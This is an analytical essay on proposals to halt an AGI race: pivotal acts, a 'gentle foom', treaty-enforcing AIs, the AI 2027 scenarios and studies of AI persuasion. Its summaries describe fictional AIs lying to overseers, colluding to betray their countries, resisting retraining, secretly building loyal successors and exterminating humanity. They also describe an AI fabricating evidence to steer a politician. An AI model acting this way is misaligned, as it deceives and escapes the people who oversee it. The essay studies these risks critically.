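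The free energy is the most doubtful of the three. A commenter pointed out that people would not let even an aligned AI take over their nuclear weapons, hack into other countries' systems or release defensive nanobots, while an unaligned AI would do any of these if it helped. So some of the free energy would remain, and an AI that used all of it would be doing something much like a pivotal act.

Christiano is harsher about the idea that a lab should gain overwhelming power and use it only to restrict computers. He argues that the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over in secret and how strongly states would respond. He thinks getting governments to restrict AI by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical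 standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival.

That is a low bar, and Christiano has serious doubts. He expects no strong consensus about the risk until AI already poses a meaningful danger of catastrophe every year. Even with a consensus, he sees a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. Not building powerful AI would require a kind of international coordination that has often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was weaker. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

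Some readers took more hope from the pandemic, because governments' early responses varied so much and a few, such as Taiwan's, were quite competent. Another replied that a virus is easier to deal with, because countries had dealt with similar ones before, masks are cheap, and a virus can't fight back intelligently.

Christiano's hopes were accordingly modest. In the comments he declined to say that there was a plan, but he said many people hoped to build enough agreement about the risk to delay AGI deployment by six months to two years if things looked dangerous, and perhaps longer with more difficult measures. This is far less than a permanent ban, but it could be valuable if AI was speeding up alignment research in the meantime.

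Christiano has since become much more alarmed. In 2022 he gave a 15% chance of a "singularity", or runaway technological change, by 2030. In November 2026 he gave a one in three chance that, if nothing slowed development, there would be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, said that the labs should stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. He still relies on open argument, in public lectures and interviews. But small contributions need time to add up, and he now expects much less time than he did in 2022.

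### The gentle foom

Alignment writers use "foom" for an AI improving itself very quickly to artificial superintelligence (ASI). If that happens, there may be no series of increasingly impressive systems to show outsiders. Otto Barten's *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do* (2025) proposes a demonstration for this case. Barten's organization, the Existential Risk Observatory, tries to inform the public about the dangers of AI.

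Barten argues that if an AI carried out the plan to burn all GPUs, people would build new ones. If they didn't understand why they weren't allowed to, they would rebel, and the AI would have to suppress them forever, or at least until somebody solved alignment, which might take decades. In his alternative, which he calls a "gentle foom", the AI shows that it could take over, harms nobody, tries hard not to break laws or damage property, and switches itself off. Humanity then freely chooses between regulating AI and letting the next one kill or suppress everyone.

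Such a demonstration could settle the question of whether an AI can become powerful enough to take over, which many people doubt. But it would be poor evidence that an AI with that power would misuse it, because the audience would have watched one gain power over everyone and then give it up. They would still have only arguments for believing that the next one would behave differently. A government could just as reasonably conclude that alignment works and that it should get such an AI for itself.

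Even an AI's ability to take over is hard to prove by acceptable means. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, under which anyone who tried to stop the AI would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Nobody can observe that unless someone tries to stop the AI. The AI could enter a real military network and leave a note, but this would be a crime and would look like an attack. If it broke into a replica instead, skeptics could say that the real network was better defended.

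The choice of audience is another problem. Critch would start with a few neutral outsiders, whereas Barten wants to reach the whole of society. An audience that wide would include rival governments, which could not check that every copy of the AI was off. They would see a company or country that could restart it at any time, which comes close to what Critch calls a threat, even if nobody intends one. Every other developer would also learn that a superintelligence can be built.

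Nobody could correct an AI capable of taking over if it changed its mind. It would have to stay obedient while it rapidly improved itself, stay within its limits while it gathered power, and shut down at the end, all on the first attempt. One reader, who had assumed that pivotal acts were meant for a time when nobody knew how to align a superintelligence, was told that somebody must know how to align it at least well enough for the act, or everyone dies. That is also true of a gentle foom, which needs about as much alignment as melting the chips does. Critch's smaller demonstrations need much less alignment because a lab can test a weaker model in a sealed facility, though they also prove less.

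Barten's plan avoids coercion, but as a result it leaves nothing in place to stop the next developer. Once the AI is off, governments have to write and enforce their regulations before another project catches up. If they fail to agree, the group that built the AI will have to decide whether to turn it back on and impose a ban after all.

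## The view that AI systems should negotiate and uphold a treaty

The parties to a treaty would jointly trust an AI to help draft the text, check compliance or carry out the terms. This AI would stay switched on, unlike the one in a gentle foom. Supporters hope it would make possible an agreement that diplomats could not reach alone, because a government cannot reliably bind its successors or even itself in the future, but an AI might be able to.

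The hope that AI could help uphold a treaty predates the present race to build advanced AI. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined the claim that attempts to regulate AI must fail because countries compete, as some efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. An intelligence explosion, as Shulman and Armstrong (2011) describe it, begins when AI can replace people in almost every field, including AI research, and then speeds up progress by designing its successors. Shulman's 2009 paper set out ways in which such software differs from nuclear weapons. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites it for the point that better government surveillance makes it harder for a private AI project to stay hidden. AI could supply some of that surveillance, and a treaty AI would also have to hold its owner to a promise, while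 nuclear weapons cannot do either.

### Finding terms and checking claims

An agreement needs terms that both sides prefer to racing, and a simple example shows why such terms should exist. Suppose a race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster for everyone. If it doesn't, the United States has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize and China has a 30% chance. Racing is then worth 56% of the prize to the United States (0.7 × 0.8) and 24% to China (0.3 × 0.8). Both would be better off with a safe agreement that gave the United States anything between 56% and 76% of the prize and China the rest. That range is 20 percentage points wide, the same as the chance of disaster, because the gain comes from avoiding the disaster.

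The two governments may disagree about the odds, however. Suppose the risk is 10%, the Americans put their chance of winning at 70%, and the Chinese put theirs at 50%. The Americans will want at least 63% and the Chinese at least 45%, which adds up to 108%. An AI adviser that both trusted could give them the same forecast and search through far more packages of concessions than a delegation has time to consider. If it forecast that the leader would almost certainly win safely, though, there would be very little to bargain over.

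Each side must also be able to check the other's claims, but the evidence is in data centers full of military and commercial secrets. A human inspector would remember the secrets in a rival's research records, whereas an AI inspector could read everything and report only whether the records showed a forbidden training run, and both sides could then erase the AI. They would first have to examine the inspector and its hardware, since a hidden instruction could make it spy or lie. Experiments can partly settle whether AI mediators and inspectors can do these jobs.

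### Binding both sides

Even with good terms and honest reports, a treaty can face what political scientists call a commitment problem. A country's promise to keep the agreement gives little assurance if the country will benefit from breaking it in five years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest a solution in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Countries with different values could compromise on a set of goals, design AI systems to pursue them, and give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce the compromise. They call this suggestion speculative.

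They argue in much more detail that an institution run by AGI could last. It would store its goals along with AI minds that had learned from the founders how to apply them in unusual cases. Copies in many places would protect it against accidents. If a working copy's values might have drifted, the institution could start fresh copies in their original state, brief them in different ways and have them debate the question. It also wouldn't depend on soldiers or officials who might change sides. They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for at least millions of years.

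The three claim that AGI would make this feasible, but they don't predict that anyone will do it. They assume somebody has solved alignment, which they suspect is possible with enough time and effort. They are more confident that the institution could preserve a record of its goals and defend itself than that its AIs would remain motivated to follow those goals.

Their analysis implies that an AI enforcing a ban on AGI might have to be at the forefront of AI, possibly by prohibiting anything better. This is because an AI has difficulty supervising another that is much more capable, since it may not understand what the other is doing. If the enforcer had the wrong aims, it would therefore be among the most dangerous AIs in the world, which is also Yudkowsky's objection to weak pivotal acts.

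### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about such a treaty. Its fictional companies are OpenBrain, the American leader in AI, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The story splits into two endings late in 2027, when OpenBrain has reason to fear that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against it.

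In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the system down. They replace it with a series of AIs, Safer-1 to Safer-4, starting with one whose reasoning people can read. Meanwhile, the President merges the other leading American projects into OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

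China now fears that it will fall hopelessly behind and wants both countries to slow down. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international agency, but agree on nothing. Both countries have already worked on ways to verify a deal, but neither wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. AI advice doesn't help at first, because when Safer-3 offers the President three strategies, including a compromise with China, he chooses the one that aims at outright victory.

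By June 2028 the United States and China both have superhuman AIs, which steer a summit through the delegates' earpieces and laptops. The American AI, Safer-4, suspects that its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned. The Americans say they can prove it if China lets them examine the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), but China suspects a trick. The Americans then offer tests that China could run in its own data centers, so no secrets would leave the country. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and the talks stall. AI lie detectors wouldn't settle the matter, because China would distrust an American one, and DeepCent-2 might have tampered with a Chinese one.

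In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China, and offers to betray it. The two AIs divide the resources of outer space according to their bargaining power. They also write a "decoy" peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. They design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both bargains and to uphold the treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Factories switch to chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI, and the two countries replace their old chips at the same pace. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

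Replacing the chips gradually makes defection harder over time. If a country defects when it has replaced 30% of its chips, it has to fight both its rival and that part of its own infrastructure. Once it has replaced most of them, its own systems will search for any data centers it has hidden, so nobody has to find every chip beforehand. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that neither side needs trust or goodwill. The governments don't have to trust each other, but they do have to trust the design of Consensus-1, and they depend on their own AIs to tell them what it will do.

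China's rulers lose power because of this trust. In about 2030, their AI systems sabotage the response to pro-democracy protests and help overthrow the government without bloodshed. Countries then join a world government that the United States plainly controls. So even in the hopeful ending, the treaty succeeds by defrauding one of the parties. A Chinese official who read the scenario would have good reason to refuse any jointly designed AI while the United States was ahead.

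*AI 2027* as a whole is a forecast. It presents the slowdown ending as a best guess at how humanity might muddle through, but doesn't recommend it and concedes that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. It also describes events after 2026 as much less predictable. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it correctly predicted the quick rise of coding agents in early 2026. This is some reason to take the forecasters seriously, but it is little evidence about secret talks between superintelligences, for which there are no trends to extrapolate. The division of outer space is best read as a story that illustrates a mechanism.

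### When the AIs bargain for themselves

In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and Agent-4 secretly builds its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than people. Only DeepCent-2 understands this, because it would do the same. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against humanity. Each tells its country's military that the other country is building terrible weapons, and an arms race follows.

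In 2029 the two AIs propose a way out, in which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, also called Consensus-1, that will supposedly want America and China to flourish. International monitors watch the Americans install it. But Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it, and it no longer has a rival. It waits until it is sure of winning, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

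The people in the story would have struggled to tell the two treaties apart. In both endings, the new AI comes from the superintelligences of both countries, monitors check the chips, and a dangerous arms race stops. The monitoring may even work perfectly, since each country does install the AI it agreed to install, but counting chips cannot reveal that AI's goals. People approve the treaty in both endings, but their approval protects nobody because their information comes from the AIs.

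The proposal needs aligned AIs on both sides. If only one side's AI is aligned, the other side's AI can make a deal that betrays its own country, and if neither is aligned, they can make one that betrays everyone. A misaligned AI can also do harm before the treaty is enforced. As an adviser, it can present the bargain that suits it as the best one available. The negotiators are using it because they couldn't find or judge such a bargain themselves, so they may not notice. More than two AIs could be involved. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines three American companies within a month of one another in AI development, so a bargain could form inside one country.

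The same condition also changes the treaty's purpose. Yudkowsky worried that the first group to align an AGI would still face others that hadn't. A treaty AI can't help with a rival superpower that hasn't aligned its AGI unless the rival accepts the leader's alignment method, which would mean trusting the leader's word about a machine critical to the rival's own country. If both countries have aligned AIs, their own projects are no longer the main danger, and the treaty's remaining purposes are to prevent war between them and to stop everyone else from building unsafe AGI.

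*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that the first AGIs will obey the people who run them. It concludes that the world could survive a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the AGIs find new ways to cooperate. Its hopeful scenario is that those governments declare a moratorium on everyone else's AGI, enforce it with their own AGIs, and share the benefits widely enough for other countries to accept the arrangement.

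### Plan A: a human treaty first

In July 2026 the same forecasters published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which is explicitly a recommendation, not a prediction. It puts events in a different order, with people making the treaty first and AIs getting final control over its most dangerous parts only about a decade later. Larsen, who presented the plan to Axios' *First look* (2026), said that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

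In the plan's scenario, a wise American president proposes joint regulation in the late 2020s. China agrees because it has similar fears and is losing the race. Each government assumes the other will cheat if it can, so they jointly control the supply of chips and inspect each other's data centers. They let AI improve at an agreed pace until it reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and then they pause. The AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centers, where people and other AIs watch them.

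Around 2040, once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents still decide ordinary policy, but if one attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Countries may give their AIs different values, and the AIs then bargain over the conflicts.

Alexander favors eventually handing over this control because he thinks agreements between people don't last. Russia and the United States maintained nuclear arms treaties for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The forecasters also assume that each side could hide about 1.5% of its chips, which might give it a decisive advantage after more than a decade. Better algorithms are another threat. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked what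 would hold the deal together once both governments knew an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, since each could then secretly run many copies.

A treaty AI could meet this need for durability, but it would arrive too late to help two distrustful governments reach their first agreement. In Plan A, people have already halted the race by political means before it arrives. Plan A is also partly a story, since it stipulates that America makes good choices while trying to have other countries behave believably. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's article about an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

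The commitment problem remains until the handover. Plan A would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could easily destroy them if the deal broke down. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such valuable, defenseless targets could tempt someone to strike first in a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence avoids part of this danger because enough weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. An AI that neither side could redirect might remove the temptation, but by the plan's own reasoning nobody could safely build one yet.

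### The risk of locking in a bad settlement

Because Consensus-1 resists later orders and retraining, neither government could correct it, and a mistake in its treaty could last as long as the AI does. The terms would also reflect which side happened to be stronger when they signed. A reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argued that people must be able to reverse any plan for aligning AI, because big changes have unforeseen effects, as when the industrial revolution led to climate change.

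Leaving future questions to the AI's own judgment may not avoid this. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors favored mostly letting AIs solve the remaining philosophical problems after the handover. The author agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy might be very difficult, and regretted not having thought about this more carefully.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that new arrangements for governing the world be explicitly temporary. This limits the damage a bad treaty can do, but it also weakens good treaties. If both sides know the AI will stop enforcing the ban in 2045, each has reason to start preparing for a race in 2044.

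Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a more promising answer in *AGI and Lock-in*. An institution could resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In a treaty between two countries, the AI could accept amendments that both governments approved and refuse any that came from only one. Neither government could cheat, but together they could fix a mistake. *AGI and Lock-in* also points out that refusing all stability is risky, since someone else may later lock in something worse. But joint amendment works only if the AI actually accepts correction, and it doesn't help people whom neither government represents.

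### Who controls the designers

A treaty that protects two governments from each other doesn't protect other people from either government. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, Safer-4 answers to a committee of five to ten technology executives and about as many officials, including the President. According to an appendix, the committee might give up its power, first to Congress and perhaps eventually to the public, or it might use its AI to end democracy and make its own rule permanent. AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible and says the members would probably have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, before outsiders understood what was at stake.

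Other countries have even less say. In the slowdown ending, they watch the arms race from outside. Alexander describes them in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth.

Supporters have partial replies. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A makes the AIs that companies train under the agreement available to everyone in the world. *AI 2027* suggests training AIs to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of later AIs. It also suggests sharing some powerful abilities widely, so that no faction has much better advice than the rest.

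These measures could help keep the AI's designers honest. They do less to address the finished AI's authority, which depends on its powers. An AI that could only prevent chips from running forbidden training would give its designers far less power to abuse than one that commanded armies. But it could not stop a government that built its own chip factory and turned the inspectors away.

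## How persuasive AI is, and with whom

Governments have to want a ban before any AI can help them uphold one, and the persuasion proposal would use an AI to convince them. Researchers have measured how well AI changes minds in experiments with more than a hundred thousand people. Nearly all of them were British or American adults who were paid to take part, so the results are good evidence of how well AI persuades voters but much weaker evidence of how well it would persuade national leaders.

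### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), assigned 76,977 people in the UK to chat with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side of one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which took nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, a typical conversation moved them 9.4 points toward the AI's side. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with about 6 for a 200-word message by the same model.

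Model size mattered less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team also tried training for persuasion directly. They built a second model to predict how far each reply would shift the listener, had the first model draft at least a dozen replies, and sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. Of the eight instructions tested, telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the AI personal information, such as the participant's politics and reasons for their view, added less than half a point.

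In that last result, the AIs were almost as persuasive without being given personal information about the people they were talking to. This is some evidence against the fear that an AI would need a detailed, and therefore dangerous, model of a president's mind to persuade the president. But these AIs were shifting opinions on British policy, and persuading a president to close down an industry may well require such a model.

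The team estimated that combining the most effective choices could produce an AI that moves people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they start out opposed. About 30% of this AI's checkable claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts also made it less accurate, with 62% of its claims accurate under that instruction and 78% under others.

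The falsehoods don't seem to be why people were persuaded, though. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A group that insisted on honesty might therefore lose fairly little persuasive power, provided that it checked the AI's claims and had enough true ones to make. The second condition could be hard to meet when arguing for a ban on AGI. The case for a ban rests partly on predictions that nobody can check yet, so an honest AI might run out of facts sooner than it would in an argument about the minimum wage.

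### AI against expert persuaders

Not long ago, AI was not clearly more persuasive than people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than human campaign messages in a test on 5,267 people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested newer models against much stronger opponents, including elite debaters and canvassers, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

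| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who began by opposing the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward they used more facts but improved by only about one point, which could be chance.

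AI also did better when money was at stake. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and a conversation with AI raised it by about 21 pence. AI is therefore already superhuman at persuading strangers in text conversations.

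The AI's lead over the coached debaters came from writing more, and faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead fell to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely.

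Accuracy made little difference here either, and participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

There is some evidence against this explanation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, covering immigration and the minimum wage. Every model was more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. But the instruction to use facts, copied from the *Science* study, made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT-5 much less so. GPT-5's effect on the share of people agreeing with it fell from 20 percentage points to 11. People's views shifted more in conversations where the AI urged them to do something and less in those where it hedged, but heavy use of sources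 and numbers was not associated with larger shifts. These are only correlations, since an AI may urge action when it can tell that someone is coming round. If hedging does weaken an argument, an AI that is candid about how uncertain AGI risk is will be less persuasive.

### What would be left of the effect in a real campaign

All these participants had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried persuading people who were just using a chatbot. In their study, 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used a chatbot much like ChatGPT for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.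 The other participants kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

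The covert chatbot tested by Velez and colleagues persuaded people very little, partly because it had few chances to. They had picked a topic with obvious links to jobs and money, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. Even the people who encountered the arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. A few passing sentences seem to do much less than a sustained discussion. Users also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. The chatbot was deliberately restrained, and a company could push harder, but more people would notice.

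Open conversation is much more persuasive. Suppose half of a country's adults support banning AGI, and one adult in ten accepts an invitation to discuss it with an AI. If the conversation has the full 21-point effect, support among participants rises from 50% to 71%, but national support rises only to 52.1%, because the other nine tenths haven't changed their minds.

The effect then fades. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested the participants in their contest with experts five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. At those rates, national support for the ban would be about 50.8% after a month and 50.3% by the time diplomats had a treaty to sign. If every adult in the country had taken part, it would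 be about 53%.

Even these figures are probably too high. In the basic income experiment, the AI argued against each person's existing view, and the people it argued toward the policy moved only about half as far as those it argued away from it. A campaign for a ban would argue in only one direction, which may be the harder one. One adult in ten is also a high guess. In a week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but none of these studies tested that.

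A campaign might do better to ask people to act than to try to change their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI ask people to sign real petitions, including one on nuclear disarmament. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. So an AI could probably get many existing supporters of a ban to write to their representatives, which would put some pressure on a government without changing anyone's mind. However, signing a petition takes almost no effort, and people might be much less likely to agree to more demanding requests.

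### From voters to heads of government

Most of the differences between a president and a survey participant make persuasion harder. AI's advantage over human persuaders comes largely from supplying facts faster than a person can type them. A president has a staff to supply facts and would probably hear the case in a meeting, where an AI limited to the speed of speech might do no better than a good human advocate. AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

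Participants also had far less at stake than a president would. They risked at most a £1 bonus, while a president who bans AGI gives up an industry and perhaps a military advantage. The humans competing with the AI were strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and a president mostly hears from such people.

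Nobody argued against the AI in these experiments, but a president who heard its case for a ban would also hear from generals, and from companies with AIs of their own. The leading developer would not be the only one with a persuasive AI. The extra training in the *Science* study made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025), which announced the study, stressed that very small, widely available models can match massive commercial ones. Opponents could also attack the AI itself. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot is less persuasive to people who think it politically biased, and officials in Beijing would be unlikely to consider an American AI neutral.

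A few things favor the AI. It would have only a handful of leaders to persuade, so its developer could spend months preparing for each of them, and low participation wouldn't matter if they all agreed to listen. It could also talk to them every day, before the effect of the last conversation faded. That would in effect make it an adviser, and some people expect AI's real influence over governments to come from that role.

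### Influence through trusted advice

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay in an online alignment forum, argues that an AI could persuade people by earning their trust and shaping their other sources of information, which people overlook when they picture a salesman. In its main example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill and learns to listen after the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely claims that a longtime adviser is disloyal. A think tank report, remarks by the chief of staff and a flood of emails from constituents all support the claim, but the AI wrote or influenced much of this evidence. Many of the AI's earlier surprising claims turned out to be true, so the politician has no special reason to doubt this one. Officials who distrusted such a capable AI would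 work more slowly than rivals who relied on it.

The essay warns about AIs that lie. An aligned AI could presumably earn the same trust and use it to tell a president, truthfully, that the country should stop building AGI.

People already trust AI a good deal. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63 and 70% of respondents had at least some trust in what AI told them about elections, public services, climate change, law and health. Officials can also be careless with AI. A commenter on the essay pointed to an English police force that banned Israeli fans from a soccer match based partly on an AI-invented earlier visit by their team.

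It's less clear that this trust is earned. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions, many of them about physics or probability, and then discuss five of them with an adviser. The adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four, and the researchers measured whether people followed its advice on the fifth. When people learned the correct answer after each question, they followed an AI that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. When they weren't told the answers, they followed the AI that had always been wrong 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw the AI make mistakes. In a further experiment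 comparing AI with human advisers, people followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

A president's situation is more like the one without answers. Advice about strategy may take years to prove right or wrong, and a president who bans AGI will never find out whether it would have killed everyone. The president would have to trust the AI on this question because of its record on other questions. People seem quite willing to do that, but the participants in the first experiment were students solving puzzles, with little to lose.

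The best reply to the essay came from a commenter, who pointed out that governments already have technical advisers who know far more than the politicians they serve and are often biased, for instance by exaggerating the threats in their own field. These advisers have some influence but are not extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expected AI advisers to be much the same unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to them. The essayist answered that an AI would be more like an adviser and an executive assistant combined. It would summarize the documents and conversations that reach the politician, and do much of the thinking that politicians now do themselves to judge whether an adviser is right. The commenter then agreed that politicians would probably be strongly tempted to defer on every question of strategy if AIs were more capable than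 the commenter had imagined, but thought it odd to call this persuasion.

So the two mostly agree that AI's influence would depend on how far it surpassed the people it advised. Leaders discount what experts tell them, and they could discount an AI's case for banning AGI unusually heavily, because an AI company's product that warns about AI looks a lot like a specialist exaggerating the threat in their own field. The commenter also doubted that developers would let their AIs speak freely about whether AIs are misaligned. Each government would presumably take advice from its own country's AI, so a ban by this route would need AIs from rival developers to reach the same conclusion, and every developer to let its AI report it. Leaders might find that agreement more convincing than any single AI's advice.

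### An experiment on officials

None of these experiments tested serving officials. An experiment that did could largely settle how far these results apply to leaders. There are too few heads of government for a trial, but there are thousands of legislators, mayors and senior civil servants, who also have staffs, interests and opponents.

The researchers would give all the officials an AI adviser for six months of ordinary work, so that it could build up a track record. They would then choose a costly measure that the officials had the power to support, such as a strict limit on a local industry, and divide the officials at random into four groups. One group would get no advice on the measure, one would hear a human expert argue for it, one would hear the AI adviser argue for it, and one would hear both the AI adviser and a rival AI arguing against it. All the officials would keep their usual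 staff. The researchers would record how the officials voted and ask them again six months later. If about half would have supported the measure anyway, the trial would need roughly 390 officials in each group, or nearly 1,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in support between two groups.

A second part would have to be a simulation, because in some cases the AI would give advice the researchers knew was bad. Without those cases, the researchers couldn't tell whether the officials were weighing the AI's reasons or just deferring to it. The fourth group matters most for a ban, since a president will always hear the other side. If this group voted much like the one that got no advice, even a superhuman persuader would probably have little effect on a president whose opponents had one too.

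## What demonstrations of AI danger have done to policy, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has run that experiment on officials, but people have been showing officials dangerous AI since at least 2023. Some of these demonstrations probably helped bring in testing rules, and one led indirectly to limits on who could use two models. None has led a government to halt AI development. Most showed what criminals or terrorists could do with AI, whereas the usual argument for a halt is that people could lose control of the AI.

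| Demonstration | Danger it showed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Faked images and voice cloning, to President Biden (2023) | Misuse | Developers had to report safety tests, until January 2025 |
| A deceptive trading AI, at the Bletchley summit (November 2023) | Loss of control | Promises to cooperate on testing, probably for other reasons |
| University exhibits, to Congress (February 2025) | Misuse | No known policy |
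| CivAI's private showings, to Washington offices (by January 2026) | Misuse | No known policy |
| AI without safeguards, to House members (April and September 2026) | Misuse | No known policy |
| Claude Mythos, to officials and software companies (April 2026) | Cyber capability | Voluntary testing, then limits on access |

### Fakes, test tubes and the order of October 2023

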